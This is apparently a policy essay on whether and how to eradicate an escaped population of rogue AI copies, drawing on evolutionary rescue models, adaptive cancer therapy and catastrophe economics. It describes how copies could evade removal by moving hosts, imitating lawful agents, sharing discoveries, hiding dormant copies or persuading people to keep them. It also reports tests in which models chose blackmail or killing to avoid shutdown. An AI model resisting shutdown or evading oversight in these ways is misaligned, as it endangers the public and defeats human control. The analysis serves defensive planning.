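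Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know which systems to disconnect first or whether the government could arrange a shutdown with the companies that ran them. Players in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet links they needed to coordinate. RAND wrote the scenario and did not test whether any of the measures would work, so the exercise is better evidence of what governments lack than of what would stop an AI.

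### The channel between the United States and China

In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China that already existed before a crisis. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up something similar. The public commitment is a single sentence, which says they will "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House published almost the same sentence, but with "SI" for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither version defines an incident, names the people who would answer a call or sets a deadline for giving a warning.

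Progress since then has been slow compared with the speed at which AI copies could spread. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identified mistrust as an obstacle a few days before the agreement.

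The channel may also be too narrow. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* says it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If a criminal in a third country retrained a Chinese open-weight model and the copies spread mainly on American servers, both governments might decide that the incident wasn't theirs to report.

A communication channel between the United States and China could make a drastic response less dangerous. If the United States disconnected undersea cables without warning, China might take it for an act of war. The two countries' armed forces have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. But a channel between two countries cannot solve the weakest-link problem, which involves every country where a copy can run.

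### What defenders can prepare now

Some of these measures are cheap and useful even if no rogue population ever appears, while others would themselves be disasters. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Measure | Cost of preparing it | Harm from using it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts between governments, cloud companies and network operators | Low | Almost none |
| Automatic cut-offs for a single data centre | Low | Short local interruption |
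| Backup communications, and reserves of food, medicine and power | Moderate to high | None |
| Plans to split national networks or close groups of data centres | Moderate, and they need legal authority | Severe economic damage |
| Global internet shutdown or nationwide power cut | High | A disaster in itself |
| Electromagnetic pulse | High | A disaster, with a risk of nuclear war |

Gruetzemacher compares automatic cut-offs to the rules that halt stock trading during a crash and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. He argues that companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. If a cut-off itself failed, it should leave the system disconnected.

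He recommends these circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Breaking the connection may end that kind of incident, but a rogue population would resume when the connection returned. Against an adversary, he therefore wants each restriction to stay in place until defenders have confirmed that the threat is gone. Data centres could also restart in a "safe mode" that lets engineers check them before normal service resumes.

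Measures against larger incidents take more preparation. Gruetzemacher suggests giving power stations physical shutdown controls that no hacker can override, and making robots stop unless they regularly receive authorisation from a human-controlled system. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted plans for shutting down particular systems without catastrophic effects on the public.

Governments would also have to decide what to ask of their citizens. Some of RAND's players thought people might help by destroying devices that could pose a danger, but others feared the public would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

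Vermeer draws a similar lesson from the weakness of his three options. If countries planned together before a crisis, they could respond quickly with local and national measures and would have less reason to attempt a global one that would probably fail. Such plans would help most against a small or slow-growing population, but they would not remove a dormant copy from a disk nobody knew about.

Reserves of food, medicine and power for an outage would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because it would do less harm. Gruetzemacher counts this as an advantage, because a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI that was considering escaping human control. But leaders would also be more likely to order a shutdown in response to a false alarm.

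## How could an eradication campaign make things worse?

A campaign that removes most of a rogue AI population may leave behind the copies that are best at avoiding removal. It may also provoke an AI that would otherwise have stayed quiet, damage systems that people depend on, or draw governments into a war.

### How resistant copies can save a shrinking population

Biologists call it "evolutionary rescue" when a resistant variant multiplies quickly enough to save a population that is heading for extinction. The same process can help a species survive a changing climate and an infection survive treatment (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014, *Evolutionary rescue*).

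*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) models a simple case in which the environment suddenly turns hostile and ordinary members of the population start to die out, but a rare variant can still grow. If the variant succeeds, the population shrinks as the ordinary members disappear, then grows again as the variant's descendants take over, so its size follows a U-shaped curve.

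For a rogue AI population, the hostile environment would be the campaign. Let N be the number of copies at the start and r the fraction by which the ordinary copies shrink in each generation, or round of copying. Each copy has a chance u per generation of producing a resistant variant, whose numbers grow by a fraction s per generation despite the campaign. The chance that a new variant rescues the population is then roughly

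1 − exp(−2Nus/r)

The shrinking generations add up to N/r copies, which produce about Nu/r variants. Most variants die out early by chance, as a lone survivor's lineage often does. When s is small, each variant has only about a 2s chance of founding a lasting lineage, and the campaign succeeds only if none does.

Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one in 10,000 chance per generation of producing a variant that grows by 10% a generation. If the campaign reduces the number of ordinary copies by 10% a generation, about ten variants appear, and the chance that at least one saves the population from extinction is 86%. If it reduces them by 50% a generation, there is less time for variants to appear, so only about two do and the chance falls to 33%.

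An experiment with bacteria fits this prediction. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013), Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg exposed hundreds of populations to different doses of an antibiotic. All the treated populations shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover.

Speed helps much less if resistant copies exist before the campaign begins. If there are k such copies, the chance that at least one founds a lasting lineage is about 1 − exp(−2ks), which doesn't depend on r. In the example, ten such copies would raise the overall chance of rescue to 98% for the slow campaign and 91% for the fast one.

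A harsher campaign can still eliminate copies that are only partly resistant. Suppose a variant's growth rate per generation is 20 percentage points higher than that of ordinary copies. If the number of ordinary copies falls by 10% per generation, the variant grows by 10% and can keep the population from dying out. If the number of ordinary copies falls by 50%, the variant declines by 30% and also dies out, but more slowly.

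A campaign that ends in a rescue can appear to be succeeding for a long time. If the slow campaign faces a single resistant copy whose lineage survives, then in Orr and Unckless's model the population would on average fall from 10,000 to a few hundred over about 38 generations before growing again. Defenders who counted only the total would see steady progress until then. They could notice the danger earlier by checking whether the copies they still found had something in common.

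Smaller populations usually produce fewer variants, which is a reason to attack early. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, found an exception when the resistant variant is slightly disadvantaged before the environment changes. Selection keeps the variant rare in a large population, though a very large one will still contain some. In a very small population, chance can spread the variant to every member, so populations of intermediate size can face the greatest risk of extinction. Fifty AI copies might similarly all descend from one that happened to use an obscure hosting company, and a campaign aimed at the large cloud providers would miss them all.

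### When removing rivals helps the resistant

The rescue formula leaves out competition. If ordinary and resistant copies need the same resources, removing the ordinary ones leaves more for the resistant ones, an effect biologists call competitive release.

*The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers infected mice with a million drug-sensitive malaria parasites and either a million or only ten resistant ones. In untreated mice, the sensitive parasites kept the resistant ones scarce. Four days of drug treatment removed most of the sensitive parasites, and the resistant ones took over. They expanded most in the mice that had started with only ten of them.

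Read and colleagues question the common medical advice to clear an infection as fast as possible. Fast treatment leaves fewer parasites to mutate, but it gives the greatest advantage to any that already resist the drug. Among treatments that restore health and prevent transmission equally well, they would choose the one that favours resistant parasites least.

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, combined the two effects in one model. The chance that resistance emerges at a drug dose c is about

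1 − exp(−[D(c) + S(c)])

where D(c) is the hazard from resistant microbes that arise during treatment and S(c) is the hazard from those already present. With no drug, the ordinary microbes hold back the resistant ones. An extremely high dose stops even the resistant ones. In between, the drug removes the competition without stopping the resistant microbes, so the hazard is greatest at some middle dose.

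Doctors can only choose doses in the range from the smallest that works to the largest a patient can tolerate. Day and Read conclude that the best dose for preventing resistance is at one end of that range. In one of their simulations, the largest tolerable dose also suppressed the resistant strain and was the best choice. When they made the strain more resistant and changed nothing else, the smallest effective dose did better. High doses then led to few but very large outbreaks of the resistant strain, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter.

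Barrett and Hoel also found that the best policy lies at an extreme, but their reason was cost. In Day and Read's model, a low dose can be best because the ordinary microbes that survive it compete with the resistant ones and help suppress them.

### Holding back against prostate cancer

Doctors have tried this approach in a small trial of men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022, *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*). The drug abiraterone usually works until resistant cells take over.

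Each man in the trial took abiraterone until his level of PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of cancer, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped until his PSA returned to its original level, and started again. This "adaptive therapy" was meant to keep enough sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. For comparison, the researchers searched hospital records for men who met the same conditions but had chosen to take the drug continuously.

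| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients whose cancer had not progressed | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent an average of 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. These are large differences, but the researchers did not randomly assign the men to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their survival. All 33 men had responded well to the drug at first. The researchers had already conceded in *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) that their comparison groups were imperfect.

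Earlier randomised trials stopped and restarted hormone treatment in men whose cancer still responded to it, and found no advantage over continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of those trials. In one, patients took the drugs for eight months before their first break, which would have left few sensitive cells to compete with resistant ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own simulations. ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, a randomised trial in Australia and New Zealand with a target of 84 patients, should provide a better test and has reached the follow-up stage.

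Containing a disease can therefore sometimes delay resistance longer than trying to eliminate the disease. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated that containment could more than double the time until treatment fails in some situations. However, adaptive therapy is meant for cancers that doctors can control but can't cure. If an attack could remove every cell, or every AI copy, there would be no reason to preserve the sensitive ones.

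### How much of this applies to AI?

Removing ordinary AI copies helps resistant ones only if the two compete. Suppose an environment can support 100,000 copies and is already full, with 100 resistant copies among them. The resistant copies can barely increase. If defenders remove all the others, and the resistant copies double every five days while they are few, they will reach 50,000 in about 50 days. If the environment could instead support ten million copies, the resistant ones would have been growing almost as fast before the campaign.

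Copies may compete little for computing power while the population is young and most vulnerable machines have not yet been taken over. Competition would matter more among copies that depend on the same fraud victims or stolen accounts.

Adaptive therapy also relies on sensitive cancer cells tending to outcompete resistant ones when treatment stops. But an AI copy that hides by working slowly could speed up again when the search ended. Pausing the campaign might then give every copy time to grow without making the population easier to remove.

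The greater difference is that AI agents can design their resistance. *Evolutionary rescue by aneuploidy in tumors exposed to anticancer drugs* lists three ways a population might survive a change in its environment: moving, changing its behaviour or changing genetically. The rescue formula covers only genetic change. An AI population could move to a host the campaign had not reached, imitate a lawful agent, or rewrite its own tools.

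A campaign might also make agents search harder for an escape. Day and Read warn that high doses become riskier if the drug itself raises the mutation rate. Agents could also share what they found, so one discovery would protect every copy that received it. The factor 2s, the chance of founding a lineage, then drops out of the formula, and the chance of rescue rises to about 1 − exp(−Nu/r). The table applies these changes to the example of 10,000 copies.

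| Assumption | Chance of rescue if ordinary copies shrink by 10% a generation | If they shrink by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Variants arise by chance | 86% | 33% |
| Ten resistant copies exist at the start | 98% | 91% |
| Variants arise ten times as often | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| Every discovery reaches all remaining copies at once | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A fast campaign that made variants ten times as common would be more likely to fail than a slow one that did not. Defenders would therefore want to prepare in secret and strike many copies at once. A series of small takedowns would show the agents how defenders find them while leaving most of the population able to adapt. Cutting communication between copies would also help, because a discovery that one copy couldn't share would protect only that copy and its descendants.

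Doctors reduce the danger of resistance by combining drugs. Alexander and colleagues note that any given single-letter change in HIV's genetic code probably arises many times a day in an untreated patient, and one such change is often enough to defeat one drug. A virus that faces several drugs needs several changes. If an AI copy had to evade two independent measures at once to survive, with a one in 10,000 chance of evading each, the chance of rescue in the slow campaign would fall from 86% to about 0.02%.

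Measures against AI would rarely be that independent. An agent that moved from a rented server to a hijacked television box, and from a company's model to an open-weight one, could escape account closures, frozen payments and the company's refusals in one step. Defenders would need to combine measures that no single move could defeat, such as closing accounts and patching the devices the agents would move to.

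### An AI with nothing to lose

Unlike bacteria under treatment, a capable AI might realise that defenders meant to delete every copy, and could change its behaviour in response.

Suppose an AI cares only about surviving. Under containment, it has a 90% chance of surviving if it stays quiet and a 20% chance if it attacks a power grid to distract its pursuers, so it stays quiet. An eradication campaign cuts those chances to 5% if it stays quiet and 10% if it attacks. Attacking is now the better choice, even though it will probably fail.

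In some tests, models have chosen harmful ways to avoid shutdown. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) mentions that versions of Claude resorted to blackmail to preserve themselves in pre-release tests. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found in testing that AI systems were willing to kill to survive. These results are weak evidence about what a dispersed population would do, since a copy facing deletion may have thousands of duplicates elsewhere and may not regard its own loss as death.

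Many rogue copies would also lack the means to retaliate. A small model running on 15 television boxes, which takes 20 minutes to write a reply, is unlikely to threaten a power grid. The argument is strongest for a capable AI that already has access to something dangerous. Defenders could try to remove that access before revealing that they were targeting the AI itself.

If a rogue AI meant to take control from people as soon as it could, leaving it alone might only postpone an attack while giving it more time to prepare. But an AI that only wanted to keep running might never attack unless people tried to delete it. Defenders would struggle to tell the two apart, because both would behave quietly at first.

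The threat of a shutdown might deter an AI from seeking control, as Gruetzemacher hopes, but only if the AI expects to fare better by holding back. A government that promises to destroy every copy, no matter how the copies behave, gives them no reason to hold back.

### Offering terms

One response is to give the AI another option. Vermeer leaves attempts to "deter, coerce, or persuade" a rogue AI out of his study but considers them likely to be critical to an overall strategy. Some AI safety researchers have suggested making deals with AIs whose aims conflict with people's. If an AI agreed to give itself up, its developer might promise to store its weights instead of deleting them, or to spend some money on a harmless project the AI cared about.

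Even a doubtful promise to store the AI if it surrendered could change its choice. In the example, it had a 5% chance of surviving if it hid and a 10% chance if it attacked. If it valued being stored as much as running free, and thought people were 50% likely to keep their promise, surrendering would give it a 50% chance of an outcome it valued equally. An AI that cared about a goal in the outside world would value storage much less.

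A deal with one copy might not bind the others. Suppose defenders offer terms to 1,000 copies and 99% of them accept. If the remaining ten can copy themselves twice as fast as defenders remove them, they will almost certainly restart the population. Dormant copies would not receive the offer, and a copy that surrendered could leave a dormant duplicate on a disk.

Offering terms of surrender could still help with eradication if the copies that surrendered became informers. Sweeps can't reach an unplugged disk, but a copy that helped hide the disk might know where it is. Defenders could check each tip and reward only those that led to a real copy. An informer might still give up a few copies to protect the rest.

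Rewarding rogue AIs for surrendering could encourage more AIs to escape. Defenders could reduce that incentive by offering terms better than deletion but worse than what an AI would get by staying under control. Storing a copy of an AI that surrendered would also leave a known remnant of the population, like the smallpox virus in guarded laboratories, and somebody could steal it.

Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could resist eradication by deceiving or persuading people. It might pay someone to keep a disk holding a copy, or convince them that deleting the copy would be murder. A harsh campaign could make such appeals more effective, and each new sympathiser might hide a copy. Offering amnesty to people who hand over copies might recover more copies than threatening them with prison.

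### Hunters that escape control

An AI released to hunt the rogue copies could itself escape control and start new outbreaks, as the live polio vaccine has. Vermeer has in mind narrow tools with little or no independence, which should be easier to control than a general-purpose agent. Defenders could also make each hunter stop unless it was reauthorised every day. But if they released a million hunters, each with an independent one in ten million chance of this safeguard failing, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one kept running. If that hunter could also copy itself, it might start a second rogue population.

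The rogue AI might also capture a hunter and remove its safeguards. It would then have a hacking tool that the defenders had built with better models than its own. Companies are developing kill switches for dangerous AI, but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

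The safest hunter would not copy itself. It could search from a data centre that its operators controlled, and the owners of infected machines could give it temporary access. This would be slower and would miss machines whose owners did not respond, but if the hunter malfunctioned, its operators could switch off the data centre.

### Lawful systems caught in the campaign

Most AI agents on the internet would be run lawfully. Suppose 10 million lawful agents and 10,000 rogue copies use the same cloud services, and a detector finds 99% of the rogue copies but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful agents. It would flag 9,900 rogue copies and 100,000 lawful agents, so fewer than one in ten flagged agents would be rogue.

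The ratio of false alarms to rogue copies found gets worse as the campaign succeeds. When only 100 rogue copies remain, the detector finds 99 of them and still flags 100,000 lawful agents. About a thousand lawful agents would lose service for every rogue copy removed, and some of those agents might be helping to run hospitals or pay wages.

A second, independent test of the same accuracy would reduce the number of lawful agents affected to 1,000, but defenders would miss about 200 of the original 10,000 rogue copies instead of 100. Containment could easily tolerate the extra 100 or so, but eradication requires removing every copy.

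Day and Read describe a similar side effect in medicine. In a study of rats with pneumonia, aggressive treatment also encouraged resistance among gut bacteria. A lower dose cured the pneumonia just as well and encouraged less resistance. Likewise, people whose lawful agents kept being shut down might disguise what the agents do, or move them to hosting companies that don't ask what their customers run. Rogue copies would then be harder to tell apart from lawful agents.

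Defenders could avoid much of this harm by suspending suspicious agents instead of deleting them, giving owners a quick way to appeal, and warning hospitals and other essential services in advance. These safeguards give rogue copies a little more time, but owners who are treated fairly are more likely to keep cooperating, and defenders will need their help to find the last copies.

### A weapon that looks like a nuclear attack

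An electromagnetic pulse aimed at the AI could start a nuclear war by mistake. Vermeer warns that even friendly nuclear powers might retaliate if governments had not communicated and the attacker had not credibly signalled its intent.

The explosions that produce the pulses would have to be spaced out, which makes a misunderstanding more likely. Each one disturbs the upper atmosphere, and the next can't work properly until the atmosphere settles. Nobody knows how long that takes. A campaign of 150 explosions would therefore look like a continuing bombardment, and before it ended, other governments would have to decide whether to respond.

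The explosions could also disable the equipment governments would use to explain their actions. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* describes how they could shut down power plants and mobile-phone towers and destroy satellites. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than the people trying to stop it.

If the nuclear powers agreed in advance, retaliation would be less likely. But they would have to believe that the AI was a greater threat than the weapons, and negotiations could give the AI time to prepare. A government that acted alone would give the AI less warning but would run the full risk of war.

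Defenders can avoid that choice if they know which data centres the AI is using. Vermeer argues that cutting power to those centres would do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation.

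## How should the risk of tolerating it be weighed against the risk of attacking it?

A rogue AI population might cause a catastrophe if left in place, but so might an attempt to destroy it. An attempt is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would bring, exceeds the attempt's direct cost plus the harm it would itself do on average.

### The break-even rule

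Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if defenders tolerate the population, p₁ the chance after a failed campaign, s the campaign's chance of success and L the loss. If success removes the risk entirely, a campaign with direct cost C and expected backfire B is worthwhile when

[p₀ − (1 − s)p₁] × L > C + B

In this example, the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and other losses are percentages of it. Tolerating the AI population carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A failed eradication campaign leaves a 12% risk, because the survivors are harder to remove or more hostile. The campaign also uses resources worth 2 more than containment would have used anyway. Its expected harm from blackouts, wrongly closed accounts and a possible war is another 2. This second figure excludes the extra danger from the survivors, which the rise from 10% to 12% already includes.

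If the campaign has a 60% chance of success, there is a 40% chance of ending up with the 12% risk, which makes the overall risk 4.8%. The risk falls by 5.2 percentage points, which outweighs the campaign's downsides, which total 4 points. With a 40% chance of success, the remaining risk is 7.2% and the reduction is only 2.8 points. The campaign would still make a catastrophe less likely, but not by enough to outweigh its downsides. It breaks even at a 50% chance of success, where the risk falls by exactly 4 points.

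Defenders can apply the same rule to each additional measure. In this example, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of success is worth 1.2. If an internet shutdown raised that chance from 60% to 70% but added 3 to the cost and backfire, defenders would do better to leave it out.

### Which inputs are least known?

The table changes one part of the example at a time and gives the chance of success a campaign would then need to break even.

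| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Direct cost is 1 instead of 2 | 42% |
| Expected backfire is 5 instead of 2 | 75% |
| A failed campaign leaves a 20% risk instead of 12% | 70% |
| A successful campaign leaves a 3% risk, because new populations may appear | 67% |
| Both risks are half as large (5% and 6%) | 83% |
| Both risks are twice as large (20% and 24%) | 33% |

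Defenders could estimate the direct cost of a campaign against the rogue AI most accurately, because most of it is spending on staff, equipment and compensation. They know much less about the risk of tolerating the AI. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. The campaign's chance of success and the risk after a failure are at least as uncertain, because nobody has fought such a campaign.

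Evidence that a population is more dangerous can weaken the case for attacking it. An AI capable enough to double the risk of tolerating it would probably also be harder to remove and more dangerous when provoked. If tolerance carried a 20% risk, a failed campaign left a 30% risk, and a campaign had only a 30% chance of eliminating the risk, attacking would raise the overall risk from 20% to 21%.

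### The argument from extreme losses

Setting the loss at 100 assumes that someone can put a limit on it. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, for some threats, the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation even if they are very unlikely.

The answer depends on whether the probability of a disaster falls faster than its size grows. Suppose a loss of 1 has a 10% chance, and each loss ten times larger is a fifth as likely. The contributions to the expected loss are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so their sum grows without limit. If each larger loss is instead a twentieth as likely, the contributions halve at every step and add up to 0.2. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" if the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly.

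Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes are more probable when we don't know the exact distribution of outcomes. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If its average and spread are known exactly, an outcome five standard deviations above average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If someone has to estimate both from five observations, the chance rises to about one in 200. Past data contain the least information about the rarest events, so collecting more ordinary data helps little. Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, society would then give up almost everything it has to remove the threat. He called this the "dismal theorem".

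He listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other threats that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change, though he judged climate change the most critical. A rogue AI population fits his description of a poorly understood threat, because we have no past cases from which to estimate the damage.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defines ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as human extinction, and treats its harm as infinite. Any chance of ruin then outweighs any finite benefit, so the paper rejects cost-benefit analysis for such risks. It adds that small risks accumulate, so someone who takes a one in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin.

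They apply this rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through the whole system, so they would allow small amounts of nuclear power, where an accident stays local, but severely restrict genetically modified crops. Weitzman considered the same crops and thought a global disaster very unlikely, since countless genetic combinations have already occurred in nature. Even people who take extreme losses seriously can disagree about which threats the rule should cover. It probably would cover a population of AIs that could design a pathogen, but might not cover one that steals small sums.

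### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), arguing that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that people would regard a fall in consumption to zero as infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

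A fat tail is also not enough to produce the theorem's result. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the calculation breaks down only if

α > 1 + k

where α measures how strongly people dislike losing consumption, and k measures how quickly larger losses become less likely. He estimated k from past economic disasters, including output declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, α would have to be more than 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is weak evidence about rogue AI, because the disasters were mostly wars and economic crises in single countries, which could recover with help from elsewhere.

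Nordhaus's point about policy applies more directly. The decision should depend only on the part of the risk that a campaign can change, so even an enormous worst case should not affect it if no available policy would prevent that outcome. If the most capable rogue AI would defeat any campaign, the harm it could do is no reason to launch one.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a response to an earlier version of these arguments, Weitzman conceded that capping the loss easily removes the infinity. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap. In the campaign example, with the direct cost and backfire fixed at 4, the required chance of success is 83% for a loss of 50, 50% for a loss of 100, and 20% for a loss of 1,000. Weitzman still favored cost-benefit analysis, but he recommended running it under many assumptions and telling policymakers when the results disagree.

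Rare outcomes can matter a great deal without being infinitely bad. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. A similar estimate for rogue AI would justify spending much more than the most likely outcome alone would, but not an unlimited amount.

There has to be a limit to what society gives up to eradicate rogue AI, partly because it faces other threats too. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when society faces several possible catastrophes, it should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own. For example, a government that would give up half its national income to remove any one of three threats cannot do so for all three.

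### Why the argument cuts both ways

If the possible loss is unlimited, a campaign's direct cost is irrelevant, but the campaign is still a mistake if it makes a catastrophe more likely. In the example, a failed campaign raises the risk from 10% to 12%, so a campaign with less than about a 17% chance of success would increase the overall risk.

Drastic measures can also bring extreme losses. Weitzman asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as deliberately altering the climate. The same question applies to a campaign that shuts down power grids or explodes nuclear warheads in space. Nobody has done either on a global scale, so their worst consequences are as hard to estimate as those of the rogue population.

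Suppose a campaign has a chance w of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. If that loss is so large that nothing else matters, the campaign is worthwhile only when

p₀ − (1 − s)p₁ > w

With a 60% chance of success, the left side is 5.2%, so a campaign would pass this test if it had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war but fail if it had a 6% chance. The argument from extreme losses therefore supports account closures and security updates much more strongly than it supports electromagnetic pulses.

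Taleb and colleagues also warn that a drastic intervention meant to prevent ruin may create new risks to the whole system. They argue that it is often wiser to remove whatever sustains the threat, and they prefer barriers that stop harm from spreading. For a rogue AI population, that would mean closing security holes and separating critical networks before releasing hunter AIs.

The comparison also depends on how many campaigns defenders have to fight. Tolerating the population puts people at risk every year, while a successful campaign does so only once. But if the population returned or a new one replaced it every ten years, defenders might fight ten campaigns in a century. If each had a 2% chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%.

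### The value of waiting

Defenders can also wait until they know more. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains why this option changes the usual comparison of costs and benefits. Money spent on a policy may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting, while lasting damage favours acting early.

In Pindyck's worked example, a government can spend $2 billion to stop a pollutant now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton. The two are equally likely. Acting now brings $2.5 billion in benefits, more than it costs, but waiting is better by $87 million because the government can save its money if the damage turns out to be low. If the pollution lasts longer, with 1% of it disappearing each year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.

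The campaign example can work the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that the population is harmless and will never cause a catastrophe. If it is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 20% under tolerance and 24% after a failed campaign. The average risks are still 10% and 12%. The table gives the net benefit of attacking now, and of waiting a year and attacking only if the population proves dangerous.

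| Decision | If dangerous | If harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now, with a 60% chance of success | 6.4 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Wait, and the chance of success stays at 60% | 6.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Wait, and the chance of success falls to 40% | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Waiting helps because defenders avoid spending 4 if the population turns out to be harmless. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of success falls below about 43% during the year. The chance of a catastrophe during that year, which the table leaves out, is another reason to act sooner, especially if the hazard is growing.

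The calculation also assumes that a year of observation reveals whether the population is dangerous. A dangerous AI might behave quietly until it was ready. If half of dangerous populations still looked harmless after a year, the average benefit of waiting would fall from 3.2 to 1.6, even if waiting did not reduce the chance of success. If observation revealed nothing, waiting would have no value.

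### When delay can't be undone

Waiting makes sense only if defenders can still change course when the evidence arrives. Weitzman doubted that people could do so with climate change, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide they add to the air is still there a century later. A rogue population poses the same problem if it spreads to devices that defenders cannot reach or leaves dormant copies behind. A hospital might restore service within days of a mistaken shutdown, but defenders might never be able to retrieve a stolen model from thousands of private disks.

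Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, find that it is better to wait and see when an invasive species spreads slowly and predictably, and to act at once when it spreads quickly and unpredictably. An AI population that grew by 5% a month would barely change during a 30-day investigation, while one that doubled every five days would become 64 times as large.

Early removal is cheaper and more likely to succeed, and although defenders have the least evidence then that the threat is real, they also need less. Suppose a campaign against only a few copies has a 90% chance of success, and its cost and backfire total 0.5. It would be worthwhile if there were even a 3% chance that the population was dangerous. Once the cost and backfire have risen to 4 and the chance of success has dropped to 40%, defenders would need to be at least 71% sure of the danger.

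If defenders attacked every population that had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, about 97 of every 100 campaigns would remove populations that would never have caused one. That error rate is acceptable if each campaign closes a few accounts and owners can appeal, but not if each one disconnects a country.

If defenders wait until they are nearly certain that the population is dangerous, attacking it may no longer be worthwhile. In this example, a campaign that cost 4 would not be worthwhile if its chance of success fell below 33%, even against a population known to be dangerous. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) similarly describes two policy thresholds, one environmental and one economic, when both the damage and the spending are irreversible.

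### Policies between the extremes

Defenders don't have to choose between tolerating the population and launching an all-out campaign. The table compares four intermediate policies.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early removal | Defenders detect the population while it has few copies on services that cooperate | It may miss dormant copies |
| Regional elimination | The region can control most routes by which copies return | Copies elsewhere can still do harm across borders |
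| Containment with preset triggers | The population grows slowly and defenders can count it | The AI may stay just below a trigger |
| Making computing power harder to steal or buy | Copies rely on insecure devices or rented servers, and new populations are likely | It may not stop copies that already have computing power |

#### Early removal

Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a highly capable AI escapes but before it builds backup infrastructure. The AI then still depends on particular computers and networks, so shutting those down might stop it. Fifty copies of a small model on three cloud providers would offer a similar opportunity, although they would be much less dangerous.

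This policy depends on decisions made before the escape. A cloud company needs to know who may order a shutdown at night and whether it will have to compensate a customer it wrongly suspects. If answering those questions takes a week and the population doubles every 1.6 days, 50 copies will become about 1,000 in that time.

Early removal is especially attractive when the escaped model's weights are secret. If the population is built on an open-weight model, defenders might have to remove it many times, so each removal has to require few resources.

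#### Regional elimination

A country might remove the population from its own networks even if the rest of the world did not. A more limited effort would protect only the networks that control power stations, hospitals and large data centres.

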